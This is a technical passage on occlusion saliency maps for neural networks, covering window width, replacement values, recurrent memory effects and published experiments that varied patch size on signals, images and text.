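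For images, the averaged map spreads one pixel's evidence in a pattern that is the product of a horizontal triangle and a vertical one. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses a 5 by 5 patch with stride 1 and gives each pixel the average drop over all patches that contain it, so one pixel of evidence marks a 9 by 9 square. The paper computes the entropy of its maps, which measures how widely the importance is spread, and finds a small trend towards higher entropy in shallower networks of equal accuracy. If contributions were additive and none were negative, the patch alone would keep the entropy at or above about 4.2 nats, which is the entropy of importance spread evenly over 64 pixels. This minimum is the same for every network, so it need not reverse the trend, but it can make differences between networks look smaller than they are.

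The effect also appears in real maps. In *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), the positive evidence around the flame in a photograph of a match grows as the patch gets larger. RISE, which uses random masks, has a similar trade-off. According to *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), large occlusions make RISE's maps accurate but coarse, while very small ones make them noisy unless the user runs more than 10,000 masks.

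### When two features merge

Put two equal one-step features, each contributing 1, at a distance $d$ from each other. A step between them that lies $u$ steps from the first feature lies $d-u$ steps from the second. If $d \le w$, its importance is

$$\left(1-\frac{u}{w}\right)+\left(1-\frac{d-u}{w}\right) = 2-\frac{d}{w}.$$

The position $u$ has dropped out. The map is therefore flat from one feature to the other, and the empty steps between them get exactly the same importance as the features themselves. A dip appears only when the distance exceeds the window width. For $w = 10$:

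| Distance | Importance at the two features | Lowest importance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

In practice, two features must be further apart than the limit of $w$ steps to look separate, because a dip from 1 to 0.9 is easy to miss on a colour scale. A user who marks everything at half the peak or above will see two bands only if the features are at least 16 steps apart, just over one and a half window widths. If the features differ in size and lie within $w$ steps of each other, the map slopes down from the larger to the smaller without a second peak.

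In a heartbeat recording, a window 25 steps wide would merge the marks for the tall spike (the R-peak) and the dip that follows it (the S-wave) if they were 25 steps apart or less. The map would then show one continuous band even if the network ignored every value between them.

### Opposite contributions cancel

A wide window can also lose a feature. Suppose one step contributes +1 and another, $d$ steps later, contributes −1. A window that hides both produces no drop. For $d \le w$, the map therefore reaches $d/w$ at the first step and $-d/w$ at the second. If the two steps are neighbours and the window has width 10, the map shows ten steps at 0.1 followed by ten at −0.1. A window of width 1 would give 1 at the first step and −1 at the second.

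In the poodle photograph from the MathWorks example, covering the head and covering the mouth had opposite effects on the score, so a mask large enough to cover both would show only the net effect.

Taking the absolute value of the drop does not recover the lost features, because the drop is already zero. This matters for *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, which combines absolute drops over time into one importance value per channel. Smearing along the time axis does little harm there, since each window hides only one channel and the result has no time positions. But cancellation inside a window can still make a channel look less important than it is. According to the paper, very large windows may obscure localised patterns.

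Some attribution methods handle positive and negative effects separately. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) compare three of them in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* and conclude that only RevealCancel, a variant of DeepLIFT, divides the effects correctly. All three need access to the network's internals, where the signs of each neuron's inputs are visible. An occlusion run returns only a class score, so the user cannot separate the positive and negative effects behind a drop in that score without more runs.

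Cancellation isn't always a mistake, however. If a classifier's score is the rise from one sample to the next, a signal that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1. With zero as the replacement value, hiding the second sample gives a drop of 5, and hiding the first gives a drop of −4. Hiding both gives a drop of 1, which is the right size for the feature the classifier responds to. A classifier that responds to two separate features could also produce drops of 5 and −4, so the drops alone don't show whether the samples form one feature or two.

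### The toy classifier at wider settings

The toy classifier is not additive, but its map still widens with the window:

| Width | Peak of the map | Steps at half the peak or more | Steps with any importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 9–12 | 8–13 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 8–13 | 6–15 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 7–14 | 4–17 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 5–16 | 1–20 |

At widths 4, 6, 8 and 12, the number of steps in the half-peak region equals the window width. At width 6 the region matches the true one exactly, steps 8 to 13, because the evidence happens to be six steps long. A user who did not know this would have no reason to prefer width 6. The peak would not help them choose either, because it keeps rising with the width.

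At width 12, with windows clipped at the ends of the sequence, all 20 steps get some importance. With only full-size windows, as in Captum, this width gives nine runs, and each hides at least five evidence steps. Every step then gets a mean drop between 0.67 and 0.96, so the half-peak rule marks the entire sequence.

The blur has a known shape, so a user can undo it afterwards if the classifier is additive. Moving the window one step forward uncovers one step and hides another, so the drop changes by the difference between their contributions. With clipped windows, the first run hides only step 1 and gives $a_1$, from which the user can recover every other contribution. But a user who knew that the classifier was additive could have used a window of width 1 and measured the contributions directly.

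The same correction fails badly on the toy classifier. Applied to the drops at width 6, it assigns +1/3 to steps 11–13, −1/3 to steps 14–16, +1/3 to steps 17–19 and −1/3 to step 20. It assigns zero to steps 8–10, which are half of the evidence. The correction assumes that a step contributes the same amount regardless of which other steps the window hides, but Ancona and colleagues showed in their comparisons that this does not hold for deep networks.

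### Credit for interactions an input takes no part in

Interactions add another kind of error because, as the formula for the drop showed, a window removes every interaction term it touches. Deng and colleagues apply this to a photograph cut into non-overlapping patches, where each pixel receives the drop for its whole patch. They prove that a pixel then gets credit for every effect that touches the patch, including other pixels' separate effects and interactions it takes no part in.

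Their study-room classifier gives 3 points for a book and 2 more for a book, desk and lamp together. If the room also has a rug that the classifier ignores, hiding the rug alone gives a drop of 0, which is correct. But if one patch covers both the book and the rug, hiding it gives a drop of 5, and both objects receive 5. On the map, the rug is then as important as the book and more important than the desk and the lamp, which receive 2 each if they share the other patch. The four values add up to 14, although the score is only 5. Hiding the objects one at a time gave a total of 9, which was also too much, but none of it went to the rug.

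Deng and colleagues judge attribution methods partly by two principles: an effect should be attributed only to the inputs that produce it, and the shares should add up to the whole effect. Hiding one input at a time violates the second principle, and hiding patches violates both. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can satisfy their principles without being ideal. The objection to the rug's score doesn't depend on these principles, because the classifier is built to ignore the rug.

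They also tested the theorem numerically on handwritten digits. For patches of 2 by 2 pixels on a small three-layer network, predictions using only single and pairwise effects differed from the measured values by 2.36% on average. The theorem doesn't depend on this test, which was mild because the replacement values were the original pixels with random noise added. The test therefore doesn't show how well single and pairwise effects would predict the result of blanking a patch.

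Sliding the window in small steps and averaging the drops reduces the problem but does not remove it. Each interaction term contributes to the importance of step $t$ in proportion to how many of the $w$ windows containing $t$ also cover a step in that term. Suppose the classifier needs two cues that are at most $w$ steps apart. No window fits between them, so every window that contains a step in the gap also hides at least one cue and produces the full drop. All the steps in the gap therefore get the same importance as the cues.

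How far the importance spreads beyond the cues depends on how the classifier combines them. For two cues 8 steps apart and a window of width 10:

| How the cues combine | Importance from one cue to the other | Steps at half the peak or more |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough for a score of 1 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Each adds 1 | 1.2 | 17 |
| Both are necessary for a score of 1 | 1 | 19 |

The classifier uses two steps in all three cases. The marked region is narrowest when the evidence is redundant, because only the few windows that hide both cues produce a drop. This is also why the toy classifier's map fits so closely at width 6. If the effects of its six evidence steps had added up, the map at that width would have marked eight steps, 7 to 14.

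The width of a marked region depends on the length of the feature, the width of the window and how the classifier combines its evidence, and a single map is not enough to separate these effects.

### Windows on images read row by row

In van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's experiments, an LSTM reads images of digits one pixel at a time, row by row, so a window of consecutive steps is a horizontal strip one pixel high. The images are 28 by 28 pixels. A window of width 10 that starts at column 25 covers the last four pixels of that row and the first six of the next, on the opposite side of the image.

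At width 10, smearing spreads saliency from one important pixel to up to nine pixels on either side in its row, but to none directly above or below unless the window wraps around. This fits the overly elongated regions that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby saw on digits at this width.

The strip also works badly for vertical strokes. In the sequence, a pixel and the one directly below it are 28 steps apart, so a window must be 29 steps long to hide both, and it also hides the 27 pixels between them. If a digit 1 is 20 rows tall, a strip of width 10 hides one row of the stroke and leaves the other 19 visible. The map can therefore be too wide across the stroke and still miss it, because so much of the stroke stays visible in each run.

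A square block avoids this. To hide 5 by 5 pixels, the user hides five groups of five consecutive steps, with each group starting 28 steps after the start of the previous one. This hides 25 steps, about 3% of the image. A continuous window covering the same block would hide $4 \times 28 + 5 = 117$ steps, or 15%.

A strip of 25 steps hides as many pixels as the block, but it can spread importance up to 24 steps from its source in either direction along the sequence, almost the width of the image. The block spreads importance at most four pixels in any direction.

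The block works because the user knows that steps 28 apart are neighbours in the picture. An ordinary signal has no such layout, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby list both the width and the fixed structure of the hidden region as weaknesses of occlusion. The LSTM still receives the pixels in sequence, so a hidden square in the picture becomes five short gaps in its input, with 23 visible steps between consecutive gaps.

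## What replaces the hidden input and how a recurrent network carries the gap forward

The additive examples so far assumed that a hidden step contributes nothing. A real classifier still receives a number at that step and responds to it like any other input. If the class score is a weighted sum, $s = \sum_i a_i x_i$, then hiding the window $W$ with replacement value $k$ gives a drop of

$$D(W) = \sum_{i \in W} a_i (x_i - k).$$

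A step whose value already equals $k$ gets a drop of zero, however large its weight. Take two steps with a weight of 3 each, one with the value 0 and the other with the value 1:

| Replacement value | Drop for the step at 0 | Drop for the step at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |

The classifier weights both steps equally, but the three maps differ completely. An occlusion map therefore shows how the input's effect differs from that of $k$, and no value of $k$ means "absent". A wider window doesn't fix this, because if every step inside it equals $k$, the drop is zero at any width.

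### What zero means in different data

In a digit image, zero is the blank background, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby consider it a sensible replacement because it erases ink. But setting blank pixels to zero changes nothing, so it cannot show whether the network relies on a blank area, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A value of 0.5 tests those areas by filling them with grey.

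Zero also has a fairly clear meaning in the particle detector signals that Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025) studied in *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, where a convolutional network finds pulses. The pulses average 200 millivolts and the noise only 10, so zero is close to the signal's level when there is no pulse. The window hides 18 samples, a small part of a pulse that rises in 10 nanoseconds and decays over 300. A window that ends partway through the decay therefore creates a sudden jump, which might look like the start of another pulse. But the network's error fell back to its base level soon after the window passed the peak, so these jumps seem to have had little effect.

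For a heartbeat recording, zero is harder to justify. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) points out that no physiological condition produces an electrocardiogram in which every sample is zero. The paper instead compares the signal with a real recording made at rest, shifted in time to give the closest match. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby filtered out frequencies below 3 Hz, which removes the constant level and puts zero near their signals' long-run average. A single time step set to zero is then not unusual, but 25 in a row can form a flat line where a spike would normally appear.

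In other sensor data, zero is an actual measurement. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses pressure signals in which zero means ambient pressure. It compares three references for integrated gradients: constant zero, each channel without its offset, and each channel's mean. The mean removes variation over time but keeps the differences in level between channels. If a network used only those levels, replacing a window with the channel's own mean would not reveal this at any width.

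### Means, noise, interpolation and blur

*ARTA* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in sensor data, replaces hidden values with each sensor's mean, a neutral value chosen to avoid artificial jumps. This works where the signal is near its mean, but at the top of a tall spike, switching to the mean creates a jump as large as the spike.

The choice between zero and the mean may often matter little. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which tested estimates of Shapley values, found mostly small differences between a zero and an average background, though the average did better in the few cases where the difference was substantial. The two choices are almost identical when series are normalised to a mean of zero, as in the public archive that Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating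 Time Series Attributions*. They found that the most effective replacement for testing a map depended on the network, even on the same data. On two datasets, random noise worked relatively well for one architecture, while zero or a local average worked better for the other. The effect also varied between classes.

Noise keeps some of the signal's variability. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* uses noise as a second reference for integrated gradients because it preserves the mean and variance of the training data while breaking up patterns over time. But independent noise is much rougher than a smooth brain wave with the same variance.

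Linear interpolation replaces the hidden values with a straight line between the visible values on either side, which avoids jumps at the window's edges. *CoLaX* (2026) uses it on time series for this reason. If the signal is smooth, the line almost restores it when the window is narrow. Across a wide window the line removes whole peaks, but a straight line that long may be unlike anything in the training data.

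Blur replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, prefer it to a grey square because the square introduces new colours and edges, which might even raise the score for some class. However, blur has a width of its own. Inside a wide window, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 steps leaves a wave of period $P$ with

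$$e^{-2\pi^2 \cdot 3^2 / P^2}$$

of its amplitude. That is 6% for a period of 8 steps and 93% for a period of 48. Widening the window does not remove more of the slow wave unless the blur becomes stronger too. Image researchers still use both kinds of fill: *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises its masks with blur but evaluates them with grey.

Deleting the window avoids having to choose a replacement value, but it shifts every later step earlier. If the user cuts 25 steps out of a heartbeat, the waves on either side move closer together, which may change the output of a network that uses the interval between them. An LSTM trained on heartbeats of 216 steps would also receive only 191, and a network with a fixed input size could not accept the shortened sequence.

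### Sampling from what the surroundings make likely

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace a patch with many plausible values instead of a single one. Their version of prediction difference analysis fills the patch with a random sample, runs the classifier and repeats this ten times. The average probability stands for the classifier's answer when the patch is unknown. The importance of the patch is then

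$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p},$$

where $p$ is the probability on the intact image and $\bar p$ is the average over the samples. The logarithm also reduces the softmax problem: a fall from 0.9997 to 0.9933 counts as about 4.3, instead of 0.006.

The samples can come from the same location in other images, which Zintgraf and colleagues call marginal sampling, but this ignores the rest of the image. Their alternative, conditional sampling, uses a statistical model of small patches to draw values that fit the surrounding pixels. Conditional sampling produced maps that concentrated more on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling also marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

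Whether removing those marks improves the map depends on what the user wants to know. Under conditional sampling, an input counts as important only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A user who wants to know which inputs the network used would also want the map to show any predictable pixels it used. Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional sampling define absence in the same way only when the features are independent.

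The two also become more alike as a window gets wider. Suppose that each value in a signal is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise. The visible values on either side then leave the following share of the variance at the middle of the gap undetermined:

$$\frac{1-0.9^{\,w+1}}{1+0.9^{\,w+1}}$$

This is 10% at $w = 1$, 48% at $w = 9$ and 88% at $w = 25$. Conditional sampling therefore nearly restores the hidden value in a narrow gap, but the value it gives in the middle of a wide gap is almost a fresh draw. Real signals may have longer patterns that help fill the gap. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) notes that filling contiguous blocks requires this longer-range context because the local neighbours are missing.

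Zintgraf and colleagues compared patch sizes while keeping the surrounding frame two pixels wide. They therefore predicted a single hidden pixel from 24 visible ones, but the 100 hidden pixels of a 10 by 10 patch from only 96. With 10 by 10 patches, the analysis took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

### When the gap itself changes the score

A longer constant stretch usually looks less like the training data. In a signal of independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 8% of steps lie within 0.1 of zero. The chance that five particular consecutive steps all do is about three in a million. *A Diffusion Model for Regular Time Series Generation from Irregular Data* (2025) likewise notes that in real series an occasional zero is natural, but repeated zeros in an otherwise non-zero stretch are highly unlikely.

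The drop can therefore combine two effects, the loss of the hidden information and the classifier's reaction to an unfamiliar gap. The second effect can vary with position and look like a feature, because filling the window with a constant value creates a large jump at a spike and almost none on a flat stretch. If the effect were the same at every position, it would add the same amount to the whole map, and scaling the map to 0–1 would remove it.

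In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour remains visible. They call this systematic shift missingness bias and report that it correlates strongly with the fraction of the input missing. For a sequence of fixed length, that fraction grows with the window width.

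As a remedy, Sridhar and colleagues train a small linear correction on the network's outputs, with a separate version for each missing fraction. A sliding window hides the same fraction of the input wherever the edges don't cut it off, so one version would cover most of a map. However, they tested scattered gaps in images, text and tables, and contiguous gaps in a signal may need their own correction. They also train the correction to match the network's answer on the intact input, even when the gap has removed the evidence for that answer. The correction could therefore also reduce some drops caused by a real loss of evidence.

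Replacing an audio classifier's entire input shows how the network responds to the replacement alone. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,100 clips by replacing the whole spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time. None of the replacements acted as missing information. One network's top class was "silence" with zeros, "mains hum" for 857 clips with average values, and "white noise" for 969 clips with noise.

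They then hid about half of each spectrogram at a time and compared the class scores with those from the fully hidden spectrogram. Between 41% and 77% of the resulting change pointed away from the straight line between the fully hidden and the intact outputs. A map based on one class score cannot show that part of the change. This doesn't prove that the map for that class is wrong, and a narrow window hides much less than half of the input. Training one type of network on zero-filled gaps made its outputs much less erratic under zeros, but barely changed its behaviour with the other replacements.

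Some evidence suggests that hiding longer units does not always make a map more sensitive to the replacement. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) kept one test series fixed in each of four datasets and changed the set of background series ten times. KernelSHAP, a general method for estimating Shapley values, gave the least stable maps, while several methods that group time steps into segments were more stable. Others varied by dataset. Stability is a limited test, because a map can be stable and still reflect the gap.

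### How long the gap lasts in memory

A recurrent network adds another complication, because a gap can change every hidden state that follows it. Consider a network with one hidden value,

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

whose final value is the class score. If all inputs are 1, hiding the last step with a zero lowers the score by 1. Hiding a step 20 places earlier lowers it by only $0.9^{20} = 0.12$. A window of width $w$ whose last step lies $n$ steps before the end gives a drop of

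$$0.9^n \cdot \frac{1-0.9^w}{1-0.9} = 10 \cdot 0.9^n\,(1-0.9^w).$$

| Steps between the window's last step and the end | Drop at $w = 1$ | Width needed for a drop of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 17 |
| 22 | 0.10 | none is enough |

A single window width is therefore less sensitive to early inputs than to late ones. If only drops of 1 or more stand out from the background, a one-step window is enough at the end, but a 17-step window is needed 20 steps earlier. Near the end, a 17-step window would badly smear a short feature. The low importance of early inputs is correct for this network, because their effect really does fade. But a blank early stretch means only that the remaining effect of its inputs was too small to detect with that width.

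The drop in score also depends on whether the hidden steps are replaced or deleted, and on the replacement value. In a sequence of 100 ones, filling the last ten steps with zeros lowers the score by 6.5, and filling them with 0.5 lowers it by half as much. Filling them with the mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 1. Deleting them lowers the score by only 0.0005, because the ten steps before them, which are also 1, move into their place.

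In an LSTM, the gates decide how long the change lasts. Let a prime mark the values in the occluded run, and let $\delta_t = c'_t - c_t$ be the change in the memory. Subtracting the two memory updates gives

$$\delta_t = f'_t \odot \delta_{t-1} + (f'_t - f_t) \odot c_{t-1} + (i'_t \odot g'_t - i_t \odot g_t).$$

The first term carries the old change forward. That change halves in about 7 steps with a forget gate of 0.9 and in about 69 steps with 0.99. The last term is the difference in new content, which can persist after the window has passed because the gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current input.

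The middle term can make the map assign importance to the wrong steps. Suppose an early cue has stored a 1 in the memory, and the forget gate normally stays at 1 but falls to 0.9 whenever the input is zero. Replacing a window with zeros then shrinks the stored value, so the map marks the hidden steps as important even though the evidence came before them and they may have contained nothing useful. The error grows with the width of the window, since a gap of five steps leaves 0.59 of the stored value and a gap of 25 leaves 0.07.

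### Occlusion in models of biomedical signals

Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, measured how long such disturbances lasted in trained networks. They trained three networks on each of three datasets. On two datasets, the networks predicted a complete output signal, either arterial blood pressure from an electrocardiogram and an optical pulse reading, or chest vibrations from an electrocardiogram and a breathing signal. On the third, they classified 187-step heartbeats as healthy or pathological.

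Each task had three networks. The first was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory vector. The second was a CNN-GRU, which adds convolutional layers that combine neighbouring steps. The third, which was not recurrent, was a convolutional autoencoder for the signal tasks and a feedforward network for the heartbeats. The windows did not overlap.

Resta and colleagues measured how long the disturbance lasted by dividing the output into short stretches and counting those whose error exceeded a tolerance. The table gives the average number of disturbed output steps after they replaced part of the electrocardiogram with zeros.

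| Width | Pressure: GRU | Pressure: CNN-GRU | Pressure: autoencoder | Vibration: GRU | Vibration: CNN-GRU | Vibration: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 188 | 138 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 75 | 91 | 196 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 91 |
| 125 | 310 | 258 | 0 | 88 | 118 | 155 |

In the pressure task, a gap of 25 steps, or 0.2 seconds, disturbed the GRU's output for about 1.5 seconds. Making the gap 100 steps longer lengthened the disturbance by 122 steps, so the disturbance outlasted the gap by roughly the same amount. This fits a memory that fades at a rate that doesn't depend on the gap's length, although the GRU's result at width 75 doesn't follow the pattern.

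Recurrence alone may not explain slow recovery, because in the vibration task the autoencoder took longest to recover from the wider gaps. The measured duration also depends on the tolerance. Resta and colleagues note that a duration of zero means only that the error stayed below the tolerance. When 25 steps of the optical pulse were hidden, the autoencoder's pressure output changed more on average than either recurrent network's, but the disturbance lasted only about 16 steps.

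On heartbeats, they reported the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Width | GRU: zero / mean | CNN-GRU: zero / mean | Feedforward: zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.2 / 10.2 | 14.3 / 12.3 | 10.9 / 8.0 |
| 50 | 20.2 / 18.2 | 19.3 / 17.3 | 16.0 / 14.0 |
| 75 | 26.2 / 26.2 | 23.3 / 19.2 | 19.0 / 17.0 |
| 100 | 29.2 / 25.2 | 26.3 / 26.3 | 20.0 / 21.0 |
| 125 | 28.2 / 28.2 | 25.3 / 26.3 | 21.0 / 21.0 |

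Resta and colleagues call the effect of the replacement value negligible. But at width 25, the GRU lost about 30% more accuracy with zeros than with the mean. The difference disappears at width 125, perhaps because there is little accuracy left to lose. Both recurrent networks end at about 70 or 71% accuracy, and 72% of the heartbeats in the dataset are pathological, so a network could do as well by always predicting "pathological".

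They conclude that the feedforward network was the most robust, but this may be an artefact. Their paper reports the same test accuracy for it as for the GRU, 99.18%, although its validation accuracy was only 92.58%. If the test figure is a copying error and the true value is near 92%, the feedforward network's accuracy also ends near 71%, and it lost less because it started lower.

Hiding an entire signal also suggested that the replacement matters. On the validation data for blood pressure, replacing the hidden signal with zeros made the electrocardiogram look slightly more important to the GRU than the optical pulse. Using the mean instead made the optical pulse look more important, by a wider margin. On the test data, the optical pulse looked more important with both replacements.

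### Separating the current input from memory

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents that play Atari video games using an LSTM. They blurred one small region of the current frame at a time, left all earlier frames intact and measured how much the action scores changed. This is a window of width 1 in time. In Pong, their trained agent seemed to pay little attention to the ball as it approached. They explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little information from each new frame. The LSTM may still have held the ball's earlier positions in memory, in which case the saliency map missed redundant evidence spread over time.

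Greydanus and colleagues examined the memory itself by reducing every value in the LSTM's memory vector by 1% and measuring the change in the action scores. In Pong and Breakout, the change was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle, but the result for Space Invaders was less clear. They call these findings preliminary because the agent might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

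## Experiments that varied the window width

Researchers who tried several widths on trained networks have reported both failures that the arithmetic predicts. Some compared maps by eye, and others measured how the results changed with the width. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2020. More recent ones mostly vary segments or random masks instead of a sliding window.

### Widths judged by eye

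In 2018, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried window widths of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 steps on two LSTMs. One read handwritten digits row by row and classified them with 98.7% accuracy. The other sorted single heartbeats of 216 steps into four classes with 80.3% accuracy. The heartbeats came from 47 patients in the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, and the nine test patients did not appear in the training data.

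On the digits, a window of 2 steps left many apparently important features unmarked, for example in a seven, while a window of 10 steps made the marked regions too elongated. The useful range was therefore narrow, spanning less than a factor of five.

The evidence that a width of 10 elongates the marked regions is stronger than the evidence that a width of 2 misses features. At width 10, smearing alone lengthens the regions, whatever the network has learned. The strokes left blank at width 2 could contain features that the window missed or pixels that the network never needed. A person expects all the strokes of a seven to matter, but the LSTM may recognise it from a few pixels.

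Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also tried replacement values of 0, 0.5 and the mean, and compared strips with blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. The better shape depended on the replacement value. The block gave the most effective map with 0.5, but was less effective than a strip of width 5 with 0. The comparison also confounds shape with size, because the block hides 25 pixels and the strip only 5. A strip of width 25 would have been a fairer test of shape.

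The later measurements used a width of 5 steps on digits and 25 on heartbeats, both chosen by eye. These widths cover 0.6% of a digit's sequence and 12% of a heartbeat's, so neither a fixed number of steps nor a fixed share of the sequence suited both datasets.

The preference for 35-pixel masks on photographs is also a visual judgement. It came from a 2016 comparison of six mask sizes, using maps for the class "tiger cat". A smooth patch of colour over a cat looks convincing even if the network relied only on the cat's ears. Ancona and colleagues' comparison of grey squares has the same weakness.

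### Two tennis balls

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues tested occlusion on an object whose size they controlled. They placed a tennis ball in two black images of 224 by 224 pixels, making it 19 pixels wide in one and 84 in the other. They then slid square patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide over both images.

For the large ball, the patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. For the small ball, the marked region was a square that grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. Simple geometry accounts for much of this:

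| Side of the patch in pixels | 5 | 17 | 29 | 41 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the large ball it can hide | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 51% |
| Positions across at which it touches the small ball | 23 | 35 | 47 | 59 | 71 |
| Positions across at which it hides the small ball completely | 0 | 0 | 11 | 23 | 35 |

The blank maps mean that the network still recognised the large ball with 15% of it covered, wherever the patch was. A 53-pixel patch completely hides the small ball over a range 35 positions wide. If the patch is as black as the background, all of these positions produce the same empty image and the same drop, so the map has a flat top almost twice as wide as the ball.

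The way Bansal and colleagues drew their maps probably enlarged the regions further. They moved the patch three pixels at a time, used only full-size patches and stretched the resulting grid to the size of the image. With a 5-pixel patch, the grid has 74 positions per side, and stretching barely changes the scale. With a 53-pixel patch, it has 58 positions, which span about 174 pixels, so stretching them to 224 enlarges everything by 29%. A flat top 35 pixels wide becomes 45 pixels wide, and a feature 60 pixels from the centre appears about 77 pixels from it.

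The maps may also have been blank partly because the softmax was saturated. They record changes in probability, and the network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 0.998. Even if a patch removed a third of the log-odds, the probability would fall only to 0.984. A map of class scores might therefore have shown something at 29 pixels, or even at 17.

The experiment still shows that a suitable patch size depends on the size of the object. A 29-pixel patch was too small for one ball and too large for the other, although the network, class and background were the same. In an ordinary photograph, the user could at least measure the object, but its size may be a poor guide to patch size because the network may rely on only part of the object or on the background.

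### Differences measured on photographs

Bansal and colleagues then measured how much the maps changed on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They used two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. All four networks classified every photograph correctly.

They compared the map for a 29-pixel patch with the maps for the other four sizes, using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical maps. They also compared the map for a 53-pixel patch with those for 52- and 54-pixel patches. For localisation, they measured each map's error in locating the main object and calculated the standard deviation of that error across patch sizes for each photograph. The table gives the mean error, followed by the average of these standard deviations.

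| Network | Similarity, 5 to 53 pixels | Similarity, 52 to 54 pixels | Localisation error, 5 to 53 pixels | Localisation error, 52 to 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.33 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

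Changing the window width by one pixel barely altered the maps but clearly affected localisation. Bansal and colleagues write that the localisation error varied by about 10% of its mean, but their figures for the two ordinary networks give about a quarter (0.09 against a mean of 0.35, and 0.12 against 0.46). The 10% fits these figures better if it means percentage points.

This variation is surprisingly large for maps that look almost the same, and part of it probably comes from the test. Localisation tests usually count each image as either a success or a failure. If this one did, a tiny change in a map near the threshold could flip the result. The figures for the ordinary networks would then mean that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the photographs switched between success and failure between 52 and 54 pixels.

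In the same study, robust training made gradient-based maps much steadier but did not consistently help occlusion across the wide range of patch sizes. For ResNet-50, the robust version had even lower similarity. This is plausible because the training covered small changes to individual pixels, while a grey or black patch removes a whole region. A user who switches to a robust classifier therefore still has to choose a width.

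The published averages also let us compare the sizes on two more scores, deletion and insertion. The deletion score tracks the class probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed from the image, so a lower value is better. The insertion score tracks it as the same pixels are added to an empty image, so a higher value is better.

| Score | GoogLeNet: five sizes / about 53 | ResNet-50: five sizes / about 53 |
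|---|---|---|
| Insertion, higher is better | 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Deletion, lower is better | 0.146 / 0.162 | 0.234 / 0.258 |
| Localisation error, lower is better | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.46 |

Patches of about 53 pixels do clearly better than the average over five sizes on insertion, but worse on deletion and localisation. The robust networks show the same pattern for insertion and localisation, but almost no difference in deletion. Choosing the width by insertion score could therefore give a different result from choosing it by deletion score. The averages don't identify the best single size, and the differences in deletion and localisation are small compared with the variation within one photograph.

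Averages also hide photographs where no tested size worked. For one picture of a white fence that filled much of the frame, even the 53-pixel patch produced almost no drop. The fence's pattern repeats across the image, so the evidence was probably redundant.

### Windows of one, three and seven words

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues ran occlusion with windows of one, three and seven words on text tasks they had built so that the relevant words had to be, or very probably were, in a known place. With photographs, by contrast, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used.

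In one of their tasks, they shuffled sentences from different Yelp reviews, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each result as positive or negative. If the network classified it as positive, they counted a hit when the word with the highest importance came from a positive review. They did the same with newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

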